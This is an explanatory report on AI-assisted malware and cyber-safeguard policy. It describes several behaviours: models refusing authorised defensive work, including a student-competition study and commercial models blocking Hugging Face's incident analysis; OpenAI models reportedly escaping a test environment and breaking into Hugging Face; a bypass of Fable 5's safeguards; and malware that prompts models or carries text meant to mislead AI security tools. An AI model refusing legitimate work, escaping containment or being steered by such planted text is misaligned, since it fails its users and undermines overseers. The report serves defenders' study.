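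These experiments provide even less evidence about process injection. Raz and colleagues deliberately left it out of their prototype, and the Lua programs did not use it. Nearly all injection techniques share a few operations on the host's memory, so variants written by a model would probably leave much the same traces as existing malware, but none of these experiments measured that.

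## What has been found in real attacks

Most public evidence about attackers' use of language models comes from companies that run the models or sell security products. These companies see attacks that a laboratory could not reproduce, but they see only those that involve their own customers or services, and they choose which ones to publish.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, a dropper (a program that installs other malware) that was supposed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its source code. The November 2025 edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a version intended to replace all of its code every hour, probably to evade signature detection. A working version would have been metamorphic malware.

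PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its developer had switched off the function that replaced its code and had limited the number of requests to Gemini. The samples could not compromise a victim's computer or network, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind them. A finished version might soon have stopped working, because every rewrite has to preserve what the program does, including its ability to request the next rewrite. If 95% of rewrites succeeded, a copy that changed every hour would have a 29% chance of still working after a day (0.95^24).

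APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. This was the first time Google had seen malware call a language model in a live operation. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it requested commands from an open model hosted online, ran them to collect documents and information about the computer, and sent the results to the attackers.

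PROMPTSTEAL used a language model to write its commands but did not rewrite its own code, so a signature taken from one copy could still match others. An analyst who opened the file would find requests to the model instead of the commands. This makes static analysis less informative, but scanners can look for the requests, which are unusual.

Google listed five malware families that used AI, but only PROMPTFLUX was built to rewrite its own code. Geller (2025) blurred this difference in a press article, *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, by reporting that at least five families used AI to "reinvent themselves".

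| Malware | Role of AI | Stage in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts for a ransomware attack as it proceeds | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect data | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches for passwords and keys, using AI tools already on the victim's computer | Used in operations |
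| FRUITSHELL | Carries text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Used in operations |

PROMPTLOCK is the New York University ransomware prototype, so one of the five came from researchers.

### Google's reports from 2026

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported another case, HONESTCUE, malware that requested code from Gemini for its second stage. The second stage downloaded and ran other malware, while HONESTCUE's own code did not change. Google suspected that a single person or small group was behind it and was probably still working on a proof of concept. Google had not yet seen state-backed attackers gain any capability that fundamentally changed the threat.

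In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian attackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained a lot of model-written code that did nothing useful, apparently to hide the malicious parts. LONGSTREAM repeated one harmless query 32 times. Mark Washburn's 1260 virus had also used useless code this way in 1990. Such filler makes a program harder to read, but it makes malware polymorphic only if the filler differs from copy to copy.

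The May report also describes HONESTCUE as self-modifying. This seems to be a mix-up with PROMPTFLUX, since the February analysis contrasts the two on this point.

By autumn, Google was writing mostly about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* summarises a case from Google's September research. A financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations, all in less than six hours.

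Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google's November report described agents carrying out whole stages of live intrusions. One operation no longer needed a person to turn a new patch into an attack on the flaw it fixed. A few days earlier, the FBI had warned that attackers had been using one freely available agent tool since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

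The agents used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched flaws. Google observed that they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, although it expects them to become stealthier. Many of the model-written exploits in circulation did not work, but defenders still had to spend time checking them.

Researchers have also described malware that uses an AI model to choose its next move, as Markovic (2026) reported in September in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*. The article also covers a free tool from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team, for finding malware that uses AI. Using AI to choose actions could eventually matter more to behavioural detection than using it to rewrite code, because it can change what the program does and in what order.

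### Unit 42's 405 samples

These cases show what is possible, but not how often an ordinary organisation encounters such malware. Unit 42 tried to count such encounters in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It collected 405 AI-linked samples and looked for them in records from customers of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Twelve had appeared on computers that ran the company's endpoint product, and all 12 had raised alerts.

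Most of the rest were demonstrations, files that organisations had submitted to test their own defences, or ordinary malware that used an AI brand as bait. Some of the demonstration ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody could have recovered the money.

The endpoint records cover December 2024 to June 2025. They end in the month Google found PROMPTFLUX, 14 months before the report came out, so they don't cover the agents of 2026 or code from the much stronger models that attackers can now use.

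Unit 42 also accepted any sample in which AI was part of the program, the delivery or the branding, including cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in their names. One of the 12 samples found on customers' computers qualified because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-themed lures. The most widespread, a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations, is listed in the collection as a "trojanized AI application".

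The best candidates for model-written code among the 12 are the variants of FunkSec, ransomware that several research teams think a model partly wrote. Unit 42 mentions seven variants in its text but lists eight, which is the number needed to reach 12. The team takes seven builds in six days as a further sign of AI assistance. This is weak evidence, since a programmer can easily compile several altered versions of a project in a day without help.

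If the 12 samples were independent, a perfect score would also be compatible with a product that misses up to 22% of such malware. But the FunkSec variants share most of their code, and the 12 samples belong to only five families. Detecting five out of five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. Palo Alto Networks sells the product that raised the alerts, so an independent test would be more convincing.

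The 12 may be an undercount as well. Unit 42 searched for the hashes of files it already had. If a model writes a new program for each attack, the file on the victim's computer will match none of those hashes. Unit 42 could count a file that the product missed only if somebody had found the same file elsewhere.

### Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files

The security company Arctic Wolf gathered 22,331 files with signs of AI involvement from malware repositories between February 2025 and February 2026. Signature-based antivirus products had detected nothing in 39% of them, about 8,700 files, at the time of collection. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of all the files, about 310, to known targeted attacks, known attackers or established criminal groups.

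The company reads the 39% as evidence that much of this malware is new in structure, which is probably part of the explanation. But the company selected files with search rules that looked for traces of AI, such as tutorial-style comments, and a file with these traces may not be harmful or even work. Some samples failed as soon as they started because they tried to load a component that does not exist, so a scanner that ignored them did not let an attack through. The figure also describes a single moment, and antivirus companies may have added signatures for many of the files soon afterwards.

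The 1.4% figure is not the share of files that attackers used, because a program that an unknown criminal used to rob somebody would be counted in the other 98.6%.

Both companies' results can be true because they measured different things. Arctic Wolf's 39% concerns signatures alone, while Unit 42's 12 out of 12 concerns a product that also uses machine learning, sandbox analysis and behavioural detection. If signatures miss 39% of samples and the later checks miss one in ten of those, the whole product misses 3.9% and would catch all 12 of 12 independent samples about 62% of the time. Even if the later checks missed one in four, the product would still catch all 12 about 29% of the time.

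Arctic Wolf's laboratory tests support the same conclusion. When its analysts ran a subset of the samples, the company's endpoint product blocked most of them before they could start. Many of the tested samples attempted process injection or similar manipulation of memory, which the product also detected. The finding is useful because there is little other public evidence on how AI-assisted malware injects code, but the company chose the samples and tested its own product.

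About 8% of the files contained code to contact a model while running. Most uses were trivial, such as composing messages or choosing names.

### A model-written script in an ordinary intrusion

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an attack on 3 June 2026 in which an intruder logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and, within minutes, ran a script that listed the organisation's users, computers and groups. Huntress, which monitors networks for its customers, rebuilt the script from Windows logs and concluded that a language model had written it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* dates Huntress' report to 8 July.

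The rest of the attack was conventional. About half an hour later the intruder brought in a legitimate file-copying tool that criminals often use to steal data, then a well-known program for finding shared folders. The model-written script was noisy, tried five ways to find one server, and produced a formatted web page summarising its results. Huntress suspects that the intruder never asked for the page.

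Security products had signatures for the popular tools that list an organisation's accounts, but not for a script written for one occasion. The logs still recorded the script's actions, because any program that lists those accounts has to request them from the same system. In this case the model gave the intruder a small uplift: a less recognisable tool for a step that free tools already perform.

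Huntress presents the case as a success for monitoring, and the logs did preserve the evidence. However, its account suggests the intruder had already copied data from the server before moving to the shared folders.

### How analysts infer that a model wrote the code

The strongest evidence comes from records of the model's use. A provider such as Google can see requests to its own model. Malware like PROMPTSTEAL contains its requests, so anyone who captures a copy can read them. Attackers also leave working files behind. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* mentions an analysis of prompt logs, recovered from computers, that showed novices using AI to assemble buggy malware. The security company Rapid7 traced an alert to an exposed server and found that the attacker had used generative AI to test, package and monitor the delivery of malware.

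When analysts have no record of an attacker using an AI model, they look for signs of one in the code's style and text. Huntress pointed to a script with a title describing it as now fully fixed, which suggests several rounds of correction in a chat, and to an example server name that the intruder had forgotten to replace. Google's analysts were highly confident that a model had helped with an exploit they described in May, partly because the comments in its code included an invented severity score.

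Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, gives reasons to be cautious about attributing malware to AI in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026). Models tend to write a tidy comment for each function and log messages in good English. Malware authors rarely do this, but professional programmers do. Kaye also still finds placeholder names in malware, which show that the author took example code from somewhere, but people copied such code from websites by hand before language models existed. A forgotten placeholder is therefore weaker evidence of AI than Huntress implies, although the signs in the Huntress script are persuasive together.

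Analysts probably miss AI-written malware more often than they wrongly attribute malware to AI. Compilation removes comments, which are the most obvious clues. Kaye had not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI in her current job, and named VoidLink, which the security company Check Point disclosed, as an example of what would qualify. Cisco Talos' *Using AI to defeat AI* reports that a newly identified attacker used VoidLink in campaigns.

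Searching for traces of AI also gives a biased sample of who uses it. Suppose 300 novices and 300 skilled programmers each write one malicious program with a model, and obvious traces remain in 60% of the novices' programs and 10% of the others. A search would find 180 programs by novices and 30 by skilled programmers, so novices would make up 86% of the authors found but only half of the people using AI. This bias may partly explain why Arctic Wolf found that most of its samples came from unknown or less skilled authors.

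Malware can also be only partly AI-written. Arctic Wolf followed one commercial password stealer through six generations in which the developers combined model-written structure with their own refinements. Even when a model did write some of the code, the attacker may not have needed its help. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, investigators will soon learn very little about an attack just from finding that AI wrote some of its code.

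### Speed, variety and success

The strongest evidence is that AI makes attacks faster. A credential theft campaign that goes from plan to execution in six hours leaves defenders little time to respond, even if its code is ordinary. But none of these cases includes a comparison, such as the same attacker doing the same job without an AI model. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no patch yet) in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed, but one month's count is not enough to separate its effect from other causes.

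*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list that grades reported attacks by the strength of the evidence, suggests that AI is increasingly carrying out parts of attacks itself. It contains 80 incidents from 2025, and in 13 of them AI reportedly carried out part of the attack rather than just assisting a person. As of 17 November, it listed 177 incidents from 2026, 79 of them of this kind. The list covers frauds with faked voices and video as well as malware. It counts only attacks that people wrote up, so growing interest in the subject may explain some of the increase. Only 57 of the 289 incidents since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

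Attackers have used AI models to write one-off scripts and filler code, which are easy ways to make a hash or signature useless. The self-rewriting program that most resembles the popular idea of AI-generated polymorphic malware was unfinished when Google found it. None of the successful attacks described here clearly depended on malware that changed its own code.

Success is the hardest thing to judge, because an undetected attack leaves no alert, sample or report. Unit 42's conclusion that AI "does not evade detection" can apply only to malware that somebody detected. The same selection bias affects every collection of captured malware, whether people or AI wrote it.

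Researchers could partly estimate how many intrusions go unfound by having two teams search the same networks independently. Suppose one team found 40 intrusions and the other found 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team would have found 30% of the first team's intrusions. If it also found 30% of all intrusions, there would be 100 in total, and the two teams together would have found 58. The true total would probably be higher, because an intrusion that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other.

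Evidence from the attackers' side partly avoids this problem. Google discovered the patch-to-exploit operation on a server the attackers had left exposed, so finding the files there did not depend on a victim raising an alarm. Model providers' records have the same advantage, but they don't cover anyone who runs an open model on their own computer.

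## Refusals, verified access and the law

Companies that run language models can refuse requests for malicious code, and some also refuse a good deal of other security work. Some of these refusals hinder defenders, because someone studying an attack uses much the same words as someone planning one, and often has to paste in the attacker's code.

### How often models refused student defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders' requests, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from someone doing authorised defensive work, and the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 34.3% of requests for help with malware analysis, 43.8% for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make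 it harder to attack) and none for log analysis.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. Providers have since loosened safeguards for users they have verified, but some have made their default safeguards stricter.

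The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when a request looked suspicious, but a further test with reworded prompts suggested that the claim itself was part of the cause. The models refused 50% of prompts with both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation, though the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

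The researchers also tried to predict which prompts the models had refused. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, a program that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning picked out the refused one 83% of the time. A program that checked only for alarming words or claims of authorisation did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore seem to have reacted more to a general resemblance to harmful requests than to particular words.

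Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, and they also counted vague advice as refusal. This method could count a helpful answer as a refusal because it opened with a warning, or miss a useless answer that contained none of the phrases. The dataset has no requests from attackers, so it cannot be used to measure how much misuse the same safeguards prevented.

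It can even be reasonable for a model to become more suspicious when a user claims to be authorised, because anyone can make that claim. Suppose that 2% of the people who ask for a certain kind of help are attackers, and that 90% of attackers claim authorisation but half of defenders do. Attackers then make up about 3.5% of the people who make the claim. If the provider instead checked users' identity and work, and 90% of defenders but 5% of attackers passed, attackers would make up about 0.1% of the people it approved.

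### The Hugging Face incident

Current models also refuse defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered this in July 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into its systems. It first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, which refused.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the work involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

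Cisco Talos calls the incident an example of a "safety penalty", its term for what defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work. It says that switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face does not mention a delay, and says that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. Both accounts could be right, since the analysis may have been fast once it started. Hugging Face also saw an advantage in switching, because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its own systems.

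Cisco Talos points out that Hugging Face had unusual expertise in running such models, and that most organisations could not have switched so easily. Hugging Face advised defenders to have their own model ready before an incident, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

### Anthropic's four categories

Much of the work that Hugging Face wanted done was harmless by Anthropic's own classification. Soon after restoring access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the model's classifiers should block. These classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the model from responding.

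| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing, improving or debugging malware; evading antivirus and EDR products | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in); writing exploits | Block until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
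| Benign use | Reverse engineering malware; incident response; education | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic places these activities in the prohibited category on the grounds that they help attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, including defence evasion, and says the list may change.

Requests about polymorphism and injection could fall into several categories. A student's request for an explanation of how a mutation engine works, or for help unpacking a captured sample, is benign. A request for a new polymorphic virus is malware development, and Anthropic also lists packing and obfuscation as forms of defence evasion. A harmless program that injects code into another process to test an EDR product is harder to classify, because it contains nothing malicious but imitates an attack, as the red-team exercises in the high-risk category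 do. A teacher who wants to disarm a real sample would be asking the model to modify malware, which Anthropic's wording prohibits even though the change would make the sample safer.

The prohibition applies regardless of uplift. By contrast, Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways of bypassing its safeguards starts with how far the result takes an attacker beyond existing tools. One example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe, but would now get the lowest rating because every scanner detects the flaw. A bypass that produced only a copy of a 1990s virus would probably also rate lowest by that measure, yet a request for the virus remains prohibited.

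### The safety margin

A classifier cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the safety margin and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin gives some protection against bypasses, since a small bypass may only unlock requests that were harmless anyway.

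The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless ones a wider margin blocks for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose that a model receives 10,000 requests about security in a day, 20 of them harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier stops 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. With a wide one, it stops 99% and wrongly blocks 5%. The wide margin reduces the harmful requests that get through from 2 a day to one every five days, but raises the number of harmless requests blocked from about 100 a day to about 500. That is over 200 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped. Blocking that many could be justified if the harmful requests were for help in attacking a power grid, but may not be if they were for code that anyone can download.

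On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the researchers' report, so the bypass had provided little additional capability. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

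Security researchers had already complained about Fable's refusals. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM was among those who had seen it block harmless security tasks at launch. Anthropic described the safeguards as stricter than would be ideal. The Hugging Face incident began on 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 returned, so the larger margin may explain some of the refusals there.

According to an Anthropic document quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the company designed Opus 5's safeguards to block the same kinds of requests as Fable 5's, except that any user may ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code.

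### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer verified access, meaning looser safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026 and covers Opus, Sonnet and Mythos. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI's programme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described two levels above the default, one for most defensive work and one for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. In August, OpenAI introduced the present tiers, Blue and Red. The table gives the terms at the start of December 2026.

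| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| For malware analysis and other defensive work | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| For authorised offensive work | Red Team Access, for up to 75 people | Daybreak Red |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access, for up to 25 people who test critical systems such as power grids | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval in addition to Red |
| Open to individual applicants | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
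| Newest models in the defensive tier | Included, with looser safeguards | GPT-6.2 keeps its standard safeguards |

For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. A small testing firm also needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. The target is to answer within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though demand is delaying Red Team reviews. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so a company that first applied during a similar attack might get its answer too late.

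Both companies monitor how approved customers use their models. Anthropic normally requires these customers to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. This requirement would be a drawback for a company in Hugging Face's position that wanted to keep stolen credentials on its own systems.

The higher tier makes a large difference at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced offensive work, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers could get only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue access therefore hardly helps with offensive requests, although it may help a good deal with analysis, which the test did not cover. The test measured only how often the models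 responded, so it does not show how many attackers would pass OpenAI's checks.

### Whether approved teams may write malware

Anthropic's Red Team Access allows "offensive tool development". Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, from July, already let approved users ask for offensive security tools, but kept ransomware code blocked for everyone. The ban on all malware development that Anthropic announced the same month was for Fable 5, which the verification programme has never covered, so Red Team Access is not an exception to it.

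The October terms list activities that are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic so that others can't use it) and mass destruction of data. The list does not include malware development, but Anthropic presents the listed activities as examples, and its general usage policy still applies in full. Anthropic does not say whether an offensive tool may be malware.

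What an approved red team can get depends partly on what counts as malware. A remote-control program that a hospital's red team installs on the hospital's own computers with permission isn't malware in the usual sense, because it does nothing against the owner's will. The same program would be malware if a criminal used it. The Fable list avoids this problem by banning types of program, such as backdoors and loaders, regardless of who asks for them. An approved red team can probably get a working injection test for its own EDR product. It is much less certain to get self-varying ransomware for an exercise, and the October terms do not clearly narrow the earlier ban.

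OpenAI's terms leave a similar gap. In May it said that its safeguards would still block malware deployment, stealth and persistence (surviving a restart) for users with Trusted Access. It did not say how it would treat writing a sample for study, which is different from deploying one. The current rules for Daybreak, on OpenAI's help pages, focus on permission. They forbid dual-use activities that are malicious, unauthorised or beyond what the system's owner has allowed. OpenAI also warns there that some safeguards remain even with Red access.

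### Who is left out

Neither programme clearly covers someone who wants working examples for teaching. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but the Red Team tier is for in-house red teams, testing firms and government red teams. An approved organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, which would normally exclude students. The controls used at Calgary in 2003, such as a locked laboratory and signed agreements, would not by themselves meet any of these requirements.

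A teacher or student who applies alone can get only the defensive tier from either company. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, which excludes most school pupils. In May it said approved customers would get fewer refusals for work that included security education, but individuals with Blue access now get no reduction in refusals on GPT-6.2, its newest model. Anthropic offers its programme only to paying customers.

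Training companies have a further problem, because their students are customers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can write their own prompts, and OpenAI does not allow outside users to share an organisation's Daybreak access.

Some applicants will fail the checks despite doing legitimate work. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it might reject an organisation because of its legal environment or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. In August, OpenAI did not allow a second attempt or an appeal after a failed verification.

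Anthropic classes much of what a trainee analyst has to learn as benign, so people without approval can still get help with it. However, Anthropic's earlier October page warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis for users outside the programme.

### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. The model's developer cannot check who is using it, see what they ask for or withdraw it after misuse. Whoever runs the model decides which safeguards to keep.

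Cisco Talos argues that attackers therefore face no safety penalty, since they can choose a model that does not refuse them. It also thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability that used to make commercial models worth using despite their refusals. If so, an attacker loses little when a commercial model refuses. The argument is strongest for simple malicious code, which even small open models can write fairly well after extra training. It is weaker for tasks that only the best commercial models can do, such as finding very complex flaws, and these are the tasks Anthropic most wants to keep attackers from doing.

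Refusals can also slow down attackers who could get round them. Someone who moves to an open-weight model has to rent or buy suitable hardware and set it up, and may get worse code. Defenders who switch face the same problems. Cisco Talos acknowledges that obtaining processors can take months and that most security teams lack the specialists to run a model, and suggests that organisations in the same industry could share one.

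A lecturer whom neither company would approve could use an open-weight model to write a class example. The university would then take on all the provider's responsibilities, including deciding who may use the model and keeping records. If a student misused the model, no outside company would see the requests.

### The law on making and supplying tools

Criminal law also applies to someone who obtains malicious code, from a model or elsewhere. In 1995 a British court sentenced Chris Pile, who called himself the Black Baron, to 18 months in prison. He had written two viruses, Pathogen and Queeg, and the polymorphic engine they used, which he made available to other virus writers. He admitted ten counts of unauthorised access to computers and unauthorised modification of their contents, and one of inciting others to spread viruses. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 did not yet prohibit making or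 supplying such tools, so the prosecution had to rely on what the viruses did to other people's computers and on what Pile had encouraged others to do.

Later laws deal with tools directly. The Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to criminalise acts including unauthorised access to computers and interference with data or systems. Article 6 extends this to anyone who intentionally and without right makes, sells, distributes or possesses a program "designed or adapted primarily" for such an offence, intending that somebody use it for one.

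The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters rejected covering only tools designed exclusively for crime because they thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove this. They also rejected covering every tool, because only a person's intent would then separate a crime from ordinary business.

Article 6 explicitly exempts people from criminal liability if their purpose is not to commit an offence, and it gives "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system" as an example. A red team that writes an injection test for its own organisation is clearly exempt. The article doesn't mention teaching, but it introduces its example with "such as", so a lecturer with no criminal purpose should be exempt too.

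The treaty binds countries, not individuals, and countries can opt out of much of Article 6. The United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, reserved the right not to apply the article to programs designed mainly to damage data or disrupt systems. Other American laws may still apply to someone who supplies such a program to a criminal.

In the UK, the Police and Justice Act 2006 added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act. The section applies to any "article", which includes a program or data in electronic form, and creates three offences with a maximum sentence of two years in prison:

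- making, adapting or supplying an article with the intention that somebody use it to commit or assist a computer misuse offence
- supplying an article in the belief that somebody is likely to use it in this way
- obtaining an article in order to commit or assist such an offence, or to supply it for that purpose

Section 3A has no separate exception for authorised testing, and usually needs none, because testing with the owner's permission is not a computer misuse offence. The second offence is broader than Article 6, however, because a person can commit it without wanting anyone to misuse the tool. Under their guidance, prosecutors in England and Wales should consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses, and whether its author sent it to a closed and vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly.

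A lecturer who writes a working example and uses it in an isolated laboratory is therefore unlikely to commit an offence under section 3A. Posting the same example on a public website carries more risk, particularly if the lecturer knows that criminals have used similar code. A student who obtains the example to spy on a flatmate commits an offence under the section even before using it, but a student who obtains it to learn does not.

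The section also applies to people who get code from a language model, since they may be making or obtaining an article. How it applies to the model's provider is less clear. A company can commit an offence, but Parliament wrote section 3A with human suppliers in mind, and knowing in general that some users are criminals is different from believing that a particular piece of code is likely to be used in a crime. Checking users' identity and purpose would help a provider argue that it had no such belief.

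## The arguments over letting models write working examples

Model providers have considerable legal freedom to let their models write working examples or refuse, so the dispute is mostly about which choice does more good. Explanations are much less controversial, and Anthropic intends to allow them even on Fable 5.

### The case for writing them

People who want models to write working examples can argue as follows.

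1. Defenders learn things from a working example that they can't learn from a description or a recording.
2. Comparable code is already public.
3. An attacker whom one model refuses can use other tools.
4. Refusing therefore costs attackers little and mainly burdens defenders.

A working example of process injection lets a student choose a different host process, run the program again and compare the telemetry, whereas a recording shows only one run. This supports using working examples in teaching, but it doesn't show that a model should write new ones, because students can also experiment with captured malware.

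New code has two advantages over captured malware in teaching. A teacher can ask for a program that contains a single technique, whereas a captured sample may combine a dozen, but a program that demonstrates one technique doesn't have to do anything malicious. Students also can't search for the new program's hash and read an existing analysis, but a recently captured sample that nobody has written about is just as hard to look up.

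Researchers who build AI hacking tools also argue that their work helps defenders. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed 15 prototypes. In 60% of cases the researchers justified their work as helping defenders prepare, but only three papers gave concrete advice on detecting such attacks or suggested fixes. The argument would be more convincing if most papers that made it included such advice or fixes. One team reported that its system fully succeeded in five of ten test environments, then wrote in its ethics statement that the system's limited capabilities restricted the harm it could cause.

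The claim that attackers have other tools is true of ordinary process injection, which free toolkits already perform. In an earlier dispute about such toolkits, the blogger daniel-infosec accepted in *Adding to the Dialogue* that criminals would write their own if nobody published any. But they would have to spend time and money on it that they could otherwise spend on attacks, so their own tools would only partly replace published ones.

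If a commercial model refuses a request, the nearest alternative is an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the leading open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones in its tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A four-month gap is useful if defenders can patch a flaw in that time, but it makes no difference when the code is simple enough for older open models to write.

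Refusals burden defenders, as the student competition and the Hugging Face incident showed. But models also help with a lot of risky work. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* reports that six of eight leading models never refused to look for flaws in real systems during testing. The same safeguards can block a defender who pastes in attack code but allow someone to probe a stranger's website. This supports targeting refusals better, but doesn't by itself support writing malware on request.

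### "It is already public" and the dispute over offensive tools

Security professionals argued about almost the same question before language models could write useful code. An offensive security tool is a program that performs attack techniques so that testers can imitate intruders, and many authors publish theirs for free. In 2019, Andrew Thompson of the security company FireEye argued that releasing such tools to everyone had "no viable justification".

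*Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a reply on a security blog, argued that public tools teach newcomers, let organisations check their own systems, and are easier to detect because defenders can study them too. Its best example is Mimikatz, which extracts passwords and other credentials from Windows. After Mimikatz became public, many security products added defences against it. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019), which outlines the arguments on each side, also credits Mimikatz with leading to new credential protections in Windows itself.

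Critics doubted that most organisations could benefit in this way. The blogger daniel-infosec wrote that the vast majority of companies can barely manage basic security compliance, so they are unlikely to turn a newly published tool into a detection rule. The blogger admitted that this was an impression from work with clients and proposed a survey to check it.

The reply to Thompson compares the dispute with older ones about publishing software flaws, but the comparison holds only partly. When a researcher discloses a flaw, the developer can fix it, and attackers can then no longer exploit it on updated machines. Publishing a new way to inject code may lead to better detection, as it perhaps did with Early Bird, but the underlying capability stays in the operating system.

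### Litvak's study of which tools attackers adopted

Both sides argued mostly from experience. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, observed in *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020) that very little evidence supported either view, and he tried to measure how far attackers had adopted public tools.

*The OST map*, Litvak's summary of his conference talk, describes how he compiled leading open-source tools with many different settings, extracted the resulting patterns of machine code and searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples. A match suggested that the malware's author had reused the tool's code. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' published reports, for a total of 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive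 hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129, and neither article explains the difference.

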